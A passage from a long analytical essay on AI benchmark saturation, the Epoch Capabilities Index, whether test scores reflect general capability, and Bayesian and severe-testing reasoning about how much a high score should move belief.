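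Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that when older models were rerun on the corrected set, scores rose across the board and the ranking stayed similar. Earlier conclusions about which model was stronger therefore mostly held, but the original scores had understated how much mathematics the models could do. The errors can't explain the rise in scores since the launch, because even if o4-mini's three successes were all on sound problems, it had solved only about 10% of those.

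Using AI to look for errors may also have raised scores slightly. A model is more likely to flag an error in the answer key when its own answer differs from the key than when it makes the same mistake as the question's author. Such an audit can therefore correct more of the errors that lowered models' scores than of those that raised them.

In September, Epoch declared Tier 4 saturated after Astra solved the last problem no AI had solved. Saturation here meant that each problem had been solved by at least one model, not that one model could solve them all. Astra still missed a problem in the run in which it scored 97.6%.

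By then the tier could no longer rank the best models reliably. Fable 5 scored 90.2% according to henry, which is 37 problems, one more than in June. Astra solved three more than that. If only three problems separated two equally good models, the same model would solve all three a quarter of the time, so Astra's lead could easily be luck. OpenAI's launch page gave three successive figures for Claude Fable 5.1, ranging from 78% to 87.8%, a difference of only four problems.

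The evidence that Astra had mastered this kind of problem is good but incomplete. A model can sometimes work out an answer from numerical patterns without understanding why it is right, and Tier 4 solutions are marked only on the final answer. Jay Pantone of Marquette University, who wrote the last unsolved problem, said that AI had previously looked for numerical shortcuts, but that Astra's solution was close to his own. This similarity is stronger evidence than a correct answer alone, but it concerns only one of the 41 problems.

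### How long hard benchmarks last

Tier 4 was added to FrontierMath because models had begun to catch up with the first three tiers. Those tiers had replaced easier tests such as GSM8K, on which the leading models were hard to tell apart. Other benchmarks have followed a similar course.

| Benchmark | Released | Early best score | Later best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | About 20% (2020) | 98% (2026) |
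| FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 | November 2024 | Under 2% | 87% (June 2026) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | January 2025 | Under 10% | 68% on HLE-Diamond (October 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | About 3% | 95% (September 2026) |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 | About 5% | 97.6% (September 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.5% | 99.9% (September 2026) |

Humanity's Last Exam, a large set of specialist academic questions, is the exception because it still separates strong models. On HLE-Diamond, the version in the Artificial Analysis index, Claude Opus 5.5 scored nearly twice as high as Kimi K3.1 Pro. Astra achieved the 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with the Provider Adapter harness.

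Sceptics can argue that each new test shows the last one to be a poor measure of general capability. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% on ARC-AGI-1 and 0.40% on ARC-AGI-3, although both are meant to test how well a system handles unfamiliar problems. Its ARC-AGI-1 score clearly did not establish a general ability to handle them.

But opening scores are low partly because designers look for tasks that current models fail, since a test that models already pass is of little use. The 0.40% score shows that a determined designer could find a serious weakness, but it doesn't show how common such weaknesses were.

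The opposite reading treats the saturation of one test after another as evidence of general capability. Several of these tests were meant to last, and well-informed people expected them to. According to henry, Terence Tao looked at some of FrontierMath's research-level problems in 2024 and thought AI might not solve the hardest ones for several years. If each success had come from a weakness peculiar to one test, designers who knew about the earlier weaknesses should have been able to build tests that took longer to saturate.

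This is a good argument against dismissing every result as a trick. It is a weaker argument for general capability, because a computer can instantly mark the answers to most of the tests in the table, which also makes those tests convenient to train on. The record supports the narrower conclusion that once an ability has an automatically marked test, AI companies have recently needed between six months and two years to get close to the top. Humanity's Last Exam may be an exception.

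### Chollet's end point

The sequence of tests might also stop. Chollet proposed in 2024 that AGI will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. This criterion doesn't rely on any one benchmark, so a company can't meet it just by training for a known set of puzzles.

No finite number of tasks can show that the condition has been met, although a single task can show that it has not. Designers who stop finding suitable tasks may have run out of ideas. A tester could still measure how hard such tasks have become to find by giving designers a fixed time to write new ones, then having ordinary people and AI systems attempt them before any company could practise on them. If an AI system passed every one of 300 tasks that people found easy, a standard rule of thumb (3/n) would put its failure rate on tasks of that kind below about 1%. That estimate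 would apply only to tasks written by designers of similar skill, because designers search for weaknesses rather than pick tasks at random.

Somebody would also have to decide what "easy" means. The average person solved 60% of ARC-AGI-2's tasks. OpenAI put the average tester's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games at 48%, under a rule that penalises extra moves. Many people would not call either test easy. These scores are what one would expect if it were getting harder to find tasks in this format that nearly everyone can do and leading models can't, though ARC Prize may have wanted harder tasks for other reasons.

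The range of tasks matters as much. If physical tasks count, an AI without a capable robot fails however well it reasons, because most adults can fold a shirt. If only tasks on a screen count, an AI could meet the condition and still be unable to do much of the work people do. The condition also leaves out expert ability, such as solving research problems in mathematics, because those problems are hard for ordinary people too. Chollet's proposal is therefore more useful for showing that AI still lacks some common human ability than for showing that it has all of them.

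### Tests built from unsolved problems

Another response to saturation is to ask questions that nobody has answered. FrontierMath Erdős, which Epoch launched in September 2026, consists of 68 conjectures that were open that August. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing Erdős's problems, chose them from the 652 still unsolved, looking for problems whose solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean. It gets one attempt, with limits of $300 and 72 hours.

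Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the first results. Astra solved two of the 68 problems, disproving one conjecture for $218 and proving another for $247. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Epoch then gave Astra more attempts with larger budgets, and its total rose to five at a cost of more than $220,000. Astra solved the original two on every attempt.

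A score of two against zero is still weak evidence that Astra is better than the others at such problems in general. If two models were equally good and exactly two problems separated them, the same model would solve both half the time. A benchmark can therefore be too hard to rank models, as well as too easy.

Open problems remove some of the uncertainty that surrounded Tier 4, because they have no published solution to memorise and no author's answer that might be wrong. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) also stresses that fixing the list of problems in advance reveals the failures, which company announcements usually leave out. In January 2026, a database of attempts at Erdős problems began to record failures and showed a success rate of 1% to 2%, mostly on easier problems, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*.

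Testing older models under the same conditions helps too. After OpenAI announced its unit distance result, a mathematician got the publicly available ChatGPT 5.5 Pro to reproduce it. The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?* uses this to argue that solving an open problem shows progress only if earlier models could not have done it.

Lean makes the marking reliable but the task harder, because a model may find a correct argument and run out of money while translating it into Lean. The unit distance proof took 18 pages in ordinary language and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because Lean's library lacked a result that the paper could cite. The 3% may therefore considerably understate Astra's mathematical ability. Lean also doesn't check whether the formal statement matches the original question or whether the answer matters, as SiliconANGLE (2026) pointed out about an earlier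 set of OpenAI proofs.

Nobody knows how hard an open problem is until someone solves it. Some of the benchmark's 68 conjectures may be impossible to prove or disprove from Lean's axioms, so a perfect score may be impossible. Some conjectures are also linked. Three concern the fewest colours needed to paint the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart share a colour. Mathematicians know that the answer is 5, 6 or 7, and the benchmark has a conjecture for each. Proving any one of them would settle all three, which together are worth 4.4 points, more than Astra's whole score.

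The First Proof challenge avoids some of these difficulties by using problems that their authors have solved but not published. In its second round, AI systems produced at least one passing solution to seven of the ten problems. But marking the 39 submissions took 30 expert referees, and the organisers would have to repeat that work for every new system.

Open problems also run out. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the 68 as solved by 29 October, many of them in OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs that month. Within two months, the 3% was therefore out of date as a guide to what AI could do without Epoch's limits. Once a model's training data may include those solutions, Epoch can leave out the solved problems and compare all models on the rest. If Epoch removes all 17, every earlier model will have a score of zero on the remaining 51, because any problem an earlier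 model solved will have been removed. A new model that solves just one will then appear to have done something no earlier model could, even though Astra solved two of the problems that were removed.

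## Do scores rise together across tests and in real work?

No single benchmark can track AI progress for long, because eventually it saturates or its questions change. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) therefore combines 41 benchmarks into one number for each model, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. One number can summarise so many tests only if models that do well on some tend to do well on the rest, and they generally do. It is less clear whether this is because of a single general ability or because developers work on many abilities at once. Agreement between tests also does not guarantee that a model with higher scores will do more useful work.

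### How the index works

Epoch AI compares the index to chess ratings. A chess player's rating depends on the strength of the opponents they beat, and a chess puzzle can have a rating too. In the index, each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives a model's expected score on a benchmark as

1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how fast the expected score changes around that point. The formula comes from item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had taken different exams.

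Two of the benchmarks, ARC-AGI and a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes.

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at an ECI of 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at an ECI of 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Points needed to go from 20% to 80% | About 35 | About 13 |

ARC-AGI is good at separating models whose ability is close to its difficulty, but it saturates sooner. The formula predicts that GPT-4o (ECI 128.8) would score about 3% on it and Claude Fable 5 (ECI 162.5) about 97%. GPT-4o's actual score on ARC-AGI-1 was 5%.

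The method can also compare models that have no test in common. Suppose tests X and Y both have a slope of 0.1, and model C scores 50% on X and 20% on Y. X's difficulty then equals C's capability, and Y is about 14 points harder. Model A has taken only X and scored 80%, and model B has taken only Y and scored 50%. Both results imply a capability about 14 points above C's, so A and B are equally capable despite their different scores.

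The real calculation is harder because scores are noisy and nobody knows the slopes in advance. Epoch AI estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, using a Bayesian method that gives a range of plausible values for each. The calculation uses only benchmark scores, not a model's size or release date. It leaves out any model with fewer than four scores between 10% and 90%.

The scale is arbitrary, and Epoch AI fixes it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The other values below come from a table Epoch published before GPT-6 Astra's release.

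| Model | Released | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | Fixed |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | Fixed |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 | 151.3 to 155.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 161.1 | 158.7 to 164.4 |
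| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | 154.7 to 159.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 161.6 | 158.9 to 164.7 |

The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. The intervals of Fable 5, Sol and Opus 5 overlap almost completely, so the index doesn't show which is strongest.

### Are the points all the same size?

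Epoch AI describes the ECI scale as linear, so in theory a ten-point rise is equally impressive anywhere on it. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* disputes this. It compares the ECI with IQ and argues that no measure of AI capability has units of constant size like degrees Celsius.

A little algebra supports the objection. Give each model the value A = e^C and each benchmark the value B = e^D. The expected score is then

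A^α / (A^α + B^α),

which is exactly what the original formula predicts for every model on every benchmark. But a steady rise of 14 points a year in C is exponential growth in A. Benchmark scores alone can't show which scale is the right one, because both fit them equally well.

The models fall in the same order on either scale, so the index can still be used to rank them. Claims about the pace of progress are less secure. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, proposes using it to detect a sudden acceleration, which might occur if AI began to automate AI research. But an acceleration that looks sharp on one scale could look gradual on another.

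### How closely the tests agree

Epoch AI also checked whether different tests rank models in the same order. Across 17 benchmarks, the median rank correlation between pairs of tests was 0.73, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The median was 0.79 for tests in the same category and 0.68 for tests in different categories. So a model's rank on a mathematics test predicts its rank in another field almost as well as it predicts its rank on another mathematics test.

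Part of this agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones. Epoch AI warns that tests covering a long period will show higher correlations, since models released years apart differ on almost any task. Similarly, shoe size correlates with vocabulary among children aged 5 to 15 because both increase with age.

Models released at about the same time can differ much more on a single test than their ECI scores suggest. Opus 5 and Sol came out in the same month and are half a point apart on the ECI, yet Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3's semi-private games and Sol scored 7.8%. The official harness probably held Sol back by discarding its reasoning. Even so, nobody could have predicted a nearly fourfold difference from their ECI scores.

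Epoch AI's separate indices for mathematics and software show such differences more systematically. In an example from Epoch's *Domain-specific ECI*, a model that scores 160 in mathematics and 155 overall is better at mathematics than its other results would suggest. Because Epoch rescales each index to rise at the same pace as the general one, the indices can show that a model is unusually good at mathematics for its time, but not whether AI has improved faster at mathematics than at programming.

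### One large factor and a small one

Researchers use factor analysis to estimate how many separate abilities the scores reflect. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, written in late 2025, uses a related technique, principal component analysis. This technique finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models, then a second sum that captures as much of the rest as possible, and so on.

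The first component captured about half the variance. Every benchmark had a positive weight on it, and the main ones had similar weights, from 0.30 for the science questions of GPQA Diamond to 0.19 for FrontierMath Tier 4. A model that scored higher on this component therefore tended to score higher on every benchmark. When Epoch AI compared the results with random data of the same shape, only the first component was clearly larger than noise would produce. The second was borderline, and the others were no larger than noise.

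Most models were missing scores on some tests, so the analysis filled each gap with an estimate based on the five most similar models. This may have exaggerated the first component, because it assumes that models with similar scores elsewhere would also have scored alike on the missing test, which is close to what the analysis was meant to find out.

The second component gave positive weight to tests of office work and computer use, and negative weight to video, visual puzzles and FrontierMath Tier 4. Models with high values seemed to be good at acting on a computer but weak in vision and mathematics. The component was named "Claudiness" because the five models with the highest values were all Anthropic's Claude models, while the five with the lowest were all OpenAI's. Anthropic had concentrated on programming agents, and without a similar effort in mathematics its models had not become exceptional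 at it.

That weakness didn't last. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 still scored below 10% on Tier 4 in early 2026. In June, Fable 5 scored 88% on the corrected problems and GPT-5.5 about 75%. The correction may explain some of the rise since Opus 4.5, but not Fable's lead over GPT-5.5. The second component may have reflected one company's priorities in 2025 more than a fixed trade-off between abilities.

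### One ability, or many that improve together?

Epoch AI gives two explanations for the large first component. In a "deep" world, a single ability determines how well models do at seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them and developers work on all of them.

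Separate improvements in each subject could produce much the same table of scores as an improvement in general ability. If a company has independent teams for mathematics, programming and law, and each raises its own test score by ten points a year, the three scores will be almost perfectly correlated across the company's models. A statistician would find one dominant factor, even though progress in law did nothing for mathematics.

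The difference between the two worlds matters a good deal because general capability includes tasks that nobody prepared the system for. In the deep world, a rise in the index is evidence that a model has also improved at those tasks, whereas in the contingent world it improves only at tasks someone has prepared it for. Its abilities can still become very broad in the contingent world, as long as developers can keep paying for the data and computation.

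Examples from the history of AI support each view. DeepMind's AlphaGo played Go better than any human and could do nothing else. Early language models learned only to predict the next word of ordinary web text, yet overtook specialised programs at many language tasks. Claudiness is slight evidence for the contingent world. Developers' heavy spending on training environments for particular industries is somewhat better evidence, since they would need these environments less if general improvement were enough. But training in them might also improve performance elsewhere.

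Model size is another possible reason that scores rise together. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* criticises factor models borrowed from psychology because they ignore size. The number of parameters in a language model predicts nearly all of its test scores, and people have no comparable design feature, so what looks like general ability in language models may reflect little more than size.

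In the thesis's alternative, the structured capabilities model, a model's size affects its capabilities, which in turn affect its test scores, with some measurement error. When fitted to results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a ranking of open models, it explained the data more simply than the usual factor model. The usual model's single dominant factor disappeared, and the resulting capabilities were easier to interpret.

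This shows that a dominant factor can appear without a dominant ability. But a larger network might do better at everything because it has more general ability, so the result doesn't show that large models lack it. The method is also hard to apply to the leading commercial models because their developers rarely publish model sizes.

Epoch AI suggests trying to tell the two worlds apart by finding a benchmark that measures something unusual, making sure its answers have not leaked, and checking whether its scores follow the general component. But outsiders don't know what a model trained on, so they don't know what is unusual for it. ARC-AGI-3 was a fair attempt at such a test. The leading models at its launch already had high ECI values but scored 0.5% or less, and within months their successors came close to 100%. The low scores favour the contingent world, since general progress had not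 carried over to the benchmark's games. The high scores fit either world, because outsiders can't tell how much developers had trained the newer models on similar games.

### What else should a good reasoner be good at?

A common factor is easier to interpret if researchers decide in advance which scores should go together and which should not. Freiesleben (2026) argues in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* that benchmark designers should start with this step. A nomological network is a web of expected relations between an ability, the tasks that make it up, and other abilities. The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl introduced the idea in 1955 as a basis for construct validity.

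His example is reasoning. The Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a leading theory of human abilities, places narrow tasks at the bottom, broad abilities such as reasoning and working memory in the middle, and a general factor at the top. A researcher who adopts this theory would proceed roughly as follows.

1. List the tasks that make up reasoning, such as continuing a number sequence or completing a syllogism. Then state how reasoning should relate to other abilities. It should go with working memory, for instance, and be independent of emotional intelligence.
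2. Build a benchmark for each task, and check that it agrees with other benchmarks for the same task.
3. Combine the task scores into a reasoning score, and see whether its correlations across many models match the expected ones.
4. If they don't match, revise either the benchmarks or the network.

Freiesleben prefers this to two other accounts of validity. The psychologist Denny Borsboom requires that an ability exist in the test-taker and cause the scores, which nobody can yet show for something as complex as reasoning in a language model. Samuel Messick and Michael Kane ask whether the evidence supports the conclusions people draw from a score. Freiesleben thinks their approach leaves the meaning of "reasoning" too vague, though he accepts that the approaches can complement each other.

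Epoch's correlations look less impressive by this standard. Tests of the same kind should correlate highly, and they do, but tests of different kinds correlate almost as highly, so a benchmark's label is a poor guide to which ability it measures. A general factor would explain this, but so would leaked test answers or model size. It would be more informative to find two abilities that should be unrelated according to the network and are also unrelated in models.

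A theory of human minds may not fit language models. Some studies have found models with strong reasoning and poor working memory, a combination that is unexpected under the human theory. Freiesleben replies that people will understand "reasoning" in its human sense whatever researchers intend, so the human theory is a sensible place to begin. When results conflict with the network, he would usually suspect the benchmark first. That is reasonable while benchmarks are poor, but if researchers always blamed the test, no result could count against the theory. A model might reason well despite poor working memory. Its reasoning score would then be accurate, but people would be wrong to infer from it what they would infer from a person's score.

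### From scores to useful work

The network should also connect scores to results outside testing. In Freiesleben's example, someone picks a model to fill in tax forms because of its reasoning score. They should first check that models with higher reasoning scores fill in tax forms better, a relationship psychologists call criterion validity.

METR's time horizon comes closer to measuring real work than most benchmarks do. It is the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person needs. Epoch AI reports that when the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) launched, a rise of five points roughly corresponded to a doubling of the time horizon. If that still holds, the ECI's rise of 14 points a year means the time horizon doubles about every four months. But METR's tasks are also a test, so the agreement mainly shows that scores on two kinds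 of test rise together.

Research mathematics is a more direct check, because mathematicians want proofs of open conjectures whether or not the conjectures appear in a benchmark. Models have proved a few such conjectures, but GPT-6 Astra, which scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, solved only two of the 68 in FrontierMath Erdős at the first attempt.

Customers may also disagree with the rankings. In *AI #195*, an issue of his weekly newsletter on AI, Zvi Mowshowitz reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had matched Claude Fable 5.2 on the ECI. Two issues later, in *AI #197*, he judged that the new Astra was intelligent but had become worse in many practical respects, and he kept using Claude Opus 5.5 for most things. This is one person's impression and may partly reflect habit, but an index of test scores could miss this kind of difference.

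### Why high scores may not lead to more finished work

One possible reason is that models lack the ability to get better at a job by doing it, as a new employee does, and few tests measure this. In July 2026 Epoch AI launched EBR-bench, which uses a complex board game to test whether AI systems learn from experience, and reported that they struggled. Two months later, Astra learned the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 in fewer moves than people, so the leading models may now be better at learning from experience than they were in July. Learning the rules of a short game is still far less demanding than learning a job over several months.

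Unreliability could cause the same shortfall in a model that has every skill the work requires. Suppose a job has 20 steps that must all go right. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time, independently of the others, will finish only 36% of such jobs without an error. At 99% per step, it will finish 82%. Its score on a benchmark of single steps would rise by four points, and the benchmark might look saturated, while the number of jobs done correctly more than doubled. A test score can therefore overstate a model's usefulness, and a small gain in the score can hide a large improvement. A model that notices and corrects its own mistakes would finish more jobs than this calculation implies.

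The ConceptARC results suggest that unreliability is a problem, at least for smaller models. Qwen3.5-27B solved some of the ten test inputs for nearly every puzzle, but it solved all ten for fewer than a quarter of the puzzles, and an employer would care more about how often it solved all ten.

Benchmarks also leave out much of what people do at work, and few of those Bean and colleagues reviewed used complete real-world tasks. The ECI takes only benchmarks with scores between 0 and 1, so it excludes sites such as WebDev Arena that rate models against each other. It also contained almost no computer security tests, so Epoch AI brought in 34 more benchmarks to build an index for that field. Work with no agreed right answer, such as deciding which product to build, is even harder to include.

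Developers can widen the gap by concentrating on what the tests include. Epoch AI sees some evidence that the makers of open-weight models do this more aggressively. If so, the index makes those models look closer to the leaders than they are. For example, Kimi K3 is within half a point of Claude Opus 4.8 on the ECI, but a customer might find Kimi weaker on their own tasks.

Slow human review would limit output even if the model were perfect. Suppose a programmer takes five days to add a feature, spending two writing the code and three deciding what it should do, checking it and getting colleagues' approval. If AI reduced the writing time to nothing, each feature would still take three days, so the programmer could produce at most two thirds more features.

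These causes need different remedies, and a company could tell them apart by recording where its AI projects fail. If a model lacks an ability, it will keep failing at the same kind of task, and running it again won't help. If a model is unreliable, it will sometimes fail at tasks it usually completes, so repeated attempts and better checking should help. If review is the obstacle, finished work will pile up waiting for it, and most of that work will turn out to be good.

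Mathematicians faced this checking problem in the First Proof challenge, where checking twice as many proofs from a model would have required more referees. The proof assistant Lean can do part of the checking, but most professions have no similar tool.

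## How far should one result move a reasonable person?

A high benchmark score can't prove that a system has general capability, because a system without it may get the same score. *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025) concludes that benchmarks are unsuitable measures of general intelligence. They show whether a system produces correct answers, but not whether it used general intelligence to do so. The objection is logically sound, since "a generally capable system would pass, this system passed, so it is generally capable" is the fallacy of affirming the consequent. But people often rely on evidence that falls short of proof. A typical rash doesn't prove that a child has measles, yet it makes measles more likely, and how much more depends on how often other illnesses cause the same rash. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives the size of the change.

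### A worked example

Suppose a system has just scored highly on a hard benchmark, and there are two hypotheses about it:

- G: the system has broad ability.
- N: its developer has fitted it narrowly to the test, through leaked answers, practice on similar questions or some other route.

Assume for now that exactly one of them is true. If S is the high score, Bayes' rule in odds form is

P(G | S) / P(N | S) = [P(S | G) / P(S | N)] × [P(G) / P(N)].

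The last term is the odds on G before the result. Someone who gives G a probability of 20% has odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. The term before it is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the score if G is true divided by its probability if N is true. The evidence affects the comparison between G and N only through this ratio, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* explains.

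Suppose a generally capable system would have a 0.9 probability of getting this score, and a narrowly fitted one 0.1. The ratio is 9, so the result multiplies the odds of general capability by 9. A sceptic who gave general capability a 20% chance moves from odds of 0.25 to 2.25, or 69%. An enthusiast who gave it 80% moves from odds of 4 to 36, or 97%. If the narrowly fitted system's probability were 0.8 instead, the ratio would be only 1.125 and neither person would move much.

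| Probability of G | Before the score | After, if N made the score 0.1 probable | After, if N made it 0.8 probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic | 20% | 69% | 22% |
| Enthusiast | 80% | 97% | 82% |

The enthusiast and the sceptic can still disagree about the system even if they agree completely about the evidence. The enthusiast's odds are 16 times the sceptic's both before and after the result. Strong evidence makes this difference matter less, because the gap between their probabilities has shrunk from 60 percentage points to 28.

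People who dispute what a score shows mostly disagree about its probability under N. Lowering the probability under G from 0.9 to 0.7 would still leave the sceptic at 64%, but raising the probability under N from 0.1 to 0.8 would leave the sceptic's initial estimate almost unchanged.

### How checks change the numbers

*The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that a strong score indicates broader generalisation only if the model did not train on the benchmark's data and learned the intended concepts. Testers can check the first condition with private questions and the second by changing the form of the questions. They can also limit the number of attempts. Each check the model passes rules out one way a narrowly fitted model could have got the score.

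Suppose the probability of 0.8 under N consists of 0.2 for leaked answers, 0.4 for practice on similar questions, 0.1 for a huge number of attempts and 0.1 for everything else. Suppose also that a system with broad ability would pass every check. The results are then as follows.

| What testers have ruled out | Probability of the evidence under N | Likelihood ratio | Sceptic | Enthusiast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
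| Nothing | 0.8 | 1.125 | 22% | 82% |
| Leaked answers | 0.6 | 1.5 | 27% | 86% |
| Leaks and similar practice | 0.2 | 4.5 | 53% | 95% |
| Leaks, similar practice and huge numbers of attempts | 0.1 | 9 | 69% | 97% |

These figures are invented, but they show why a private test set may not persuade someone whose main worry is practice, and what would persuade them.

Later discoveries can raise the probability under N again. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could fit a model to ARC's grid puzzles without seeing the private ones. The model writes new puzzles of the same type, solves them, checks the solutions with a program and trains on the reasoning that worked, perhaps for millions of puzzles. ARC Prize believes that something like this happened with the first two versions of the benchmark, intentionally or not. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* also suggests that training on synthetic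 data that covers the puzzles may explain most of the gains, though companies disclose too little about their training for outsiders to check. A sceptic who went up to 69% on the assumption that such fitting was unlikely, but now thinks it gave the score a probability of 0.8 under N, should go back to 22%.

### Letting a failure count

A sceptic who expected a pass under either hypothesis can reasonably give a pass little weight, but must then count a failure as evidence against G. If the probability of a pass is 0.9 under G and 0.8 under N, the probability of a failure is 0.1 under G and 0.2 under N. The likelihood ratio for a failure is therefore 0.5, so a failure lowers the sceptic's probability of G from 20% to 11%.

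The sceptic in this example gave the system an 82% chance of passing. Weighting their confidence after each outcome by the chance of that outcome gives 0.82 × 22% + 0.18 × 11%, or about 20%, which is the probability they started with. This balance holds for any test, so nobody can consistently expect one result to lower their confidence and the other to leave it unchanged. A failure can lower someone's confidence much more than a pass would raise it, but only if they thought a pass was much more likely.

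In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, one contributor treated that score as part of the evidence against very near-term AGI and recommended the ARC leaderboards as the best available measure of progress. Anyone who reasoned that way in 2025 has to treat the 95% that OpenAI reported in September 2026 as some evidence in the other direction, unless they have since learned of a reason to consider the benchmark less informative. The evidence of fitting on ARC-AGI-2 may be such a reason, but it weakens the inference from a high score more than from a low one.

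### Several passes on similar tests

If one pass moves the sceptic from 20% to 69%, a second pass with the same likelihood ratio would move them to 95%. Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the results are independent under each hypothesis. That is, once we know whether the system has broad ability or a narrow fit, learning that it passed the first test must not change its chance of passing the second.

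Benchmarks of the same type usually don't meet this condition. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* lists Gemini 3 Deep Think at 96.0% on ARC-AGI-1 and 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, and Claude Opus 4.6 at 93.0% and 68.8%. Practice on grid puzzles would help with both versions, so a model that passed the first because of this practice would be more likely to pass the second. If that chance is 0.6 rather than 0.1, the second pass has a ratio of only 1.5 and raises the sceptic's estimate from 69% to 77%. A proof of an open conjecture would add more evidence because practice on grids doesn't help with it, although the developer may have prepared the model for mathematics separately.

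### Necessary but not sufficient

ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve ARC-AGI-3, but doesn't accept a near-perfect score as proof of AGI. These views are consistent, because passing a test can be necessary for AGI without being sufficient. A pass would still be evidence of AGI, unless every other system were certain to pass too. Suppose someone gives a system a 5% chance of being AGI, and thinks that an AGI would certainly pass while other systems would pass 30% of the time. A failure would rule AGI out, and a pass would triple the chance to about 15%, which is far from proof.

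ARC Prize's response to Astra meets this standard, because ARC Prize counted the result as progress towards generalisation but denied that Astra was AGI. However, ARC Prize also says that an AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness, and Astra came close to 100% only with the Provider Adapter. If this requirement is strict, Astra had not yet met it.

People who lower their opinion of a test only because a machine has passed it will never count a pass as evidence of general intelligence. *The case for psychometric artificial general intelligence* (2021) anticipated that people might "downgrade" some tasks that seem to require general intelligence as they come to understand it better. Downgrading a test is justified when someone finds out how a system could pass it without general intelligence. The seven-million-parameter network that scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 is a good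 reason to think less of a score at that level. But arguing that a test can't have required general intelligence because a machine passed it assumes that the machine lacks general intelligence, which is the point in dispute.

A series of tests can have the same effect without anyone reasoning badly. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the gap between current AI and AGI as "definitionally a moving target" that calls for new versions of the benchmark as AI advances. If designers choose each new version because AI fails it, AI will always fail the latest one, no matter how close it is to AGI.

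### Severe tests

Deborah Mayo, a philosopher at Virginia Tech, thinks that a high likelihood ratio is not enough to support a claim. In *Severe Testing* (2025), she argues that data support a claim only if the claim has passed a severe test. This means that the data agree with the claim, and that the claim very probably would not have passed so well if it were false. A claim can therefore be probable but poorly tested. Mayo's book *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018) gives the example of the Higgs particle, which physicists thought probable long before they tested for it well in about 2012.

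If N is the only way G can be false, Mayo's second condition depends on the same figure as the sceptic's calculation. A narrowly fitted system would have missed the high score with probability 0.9 in the first version of the example and only 0.2 in the second.

But G can be false in other ways. Mayo describes someone who sees one white swan and compares the hypothesis that 90% of swans are white with the hypothesis that all swans are black. The likelihood ratio in favor of the first is infinite, yet the observation does almost nothing to rule out that only 30% are white. A comparable third hypothesis about AI, M, is that the system can master new tasks, but only where a computer can check the answers. *ARC-AGI-3* similarly suggests that reasoning models can automate any field in which they have enough knowledge and an exact measure of correctness.

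Suppose the sceptic gives 20% to G, 40% to N and 40% to M, and that the high score has a probability of 0.9 under both G and M. After the score, N falls to 7%, M rises to 62%, and G rises only to 31%. The score is strong evidence against narrow fitting but much weaker evidence for broad ability. A Bayesian can deal with this by adding M to the list, and Mayo accepts that her objection is to tests that compare two hypotheses, not to Bayesian inference in general. Unlisted hypotheses remain a problem because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, a probability calculated from an incomplete list is only an upper limit.

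Mayo's other objection concerns selection. Suppose a company tries its system on ten independent tests and announces one pass without mentioning the rest. A narrowly fitted system with a 10% chance of passing each test has a 65% chance of passing at least one. This lowers the ratio from 9 to about 1.5, so the sceptic should move to 28% rather than 69%. Bayes' rule gives the right answer if the evidence is "the company found at least one pass to announce", but outsiders often don't know how many tests there were.

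People still disagree about what to conclude when a company reports every result but stops testing as soon as the total looks good. Many Bayesians think the reason for stopping is irrelevant once the data are known. Mayo thinks it matters, because a tester who can stop at a lucky moment is more likely to find support for a false claim.

### A strong design and a weak one

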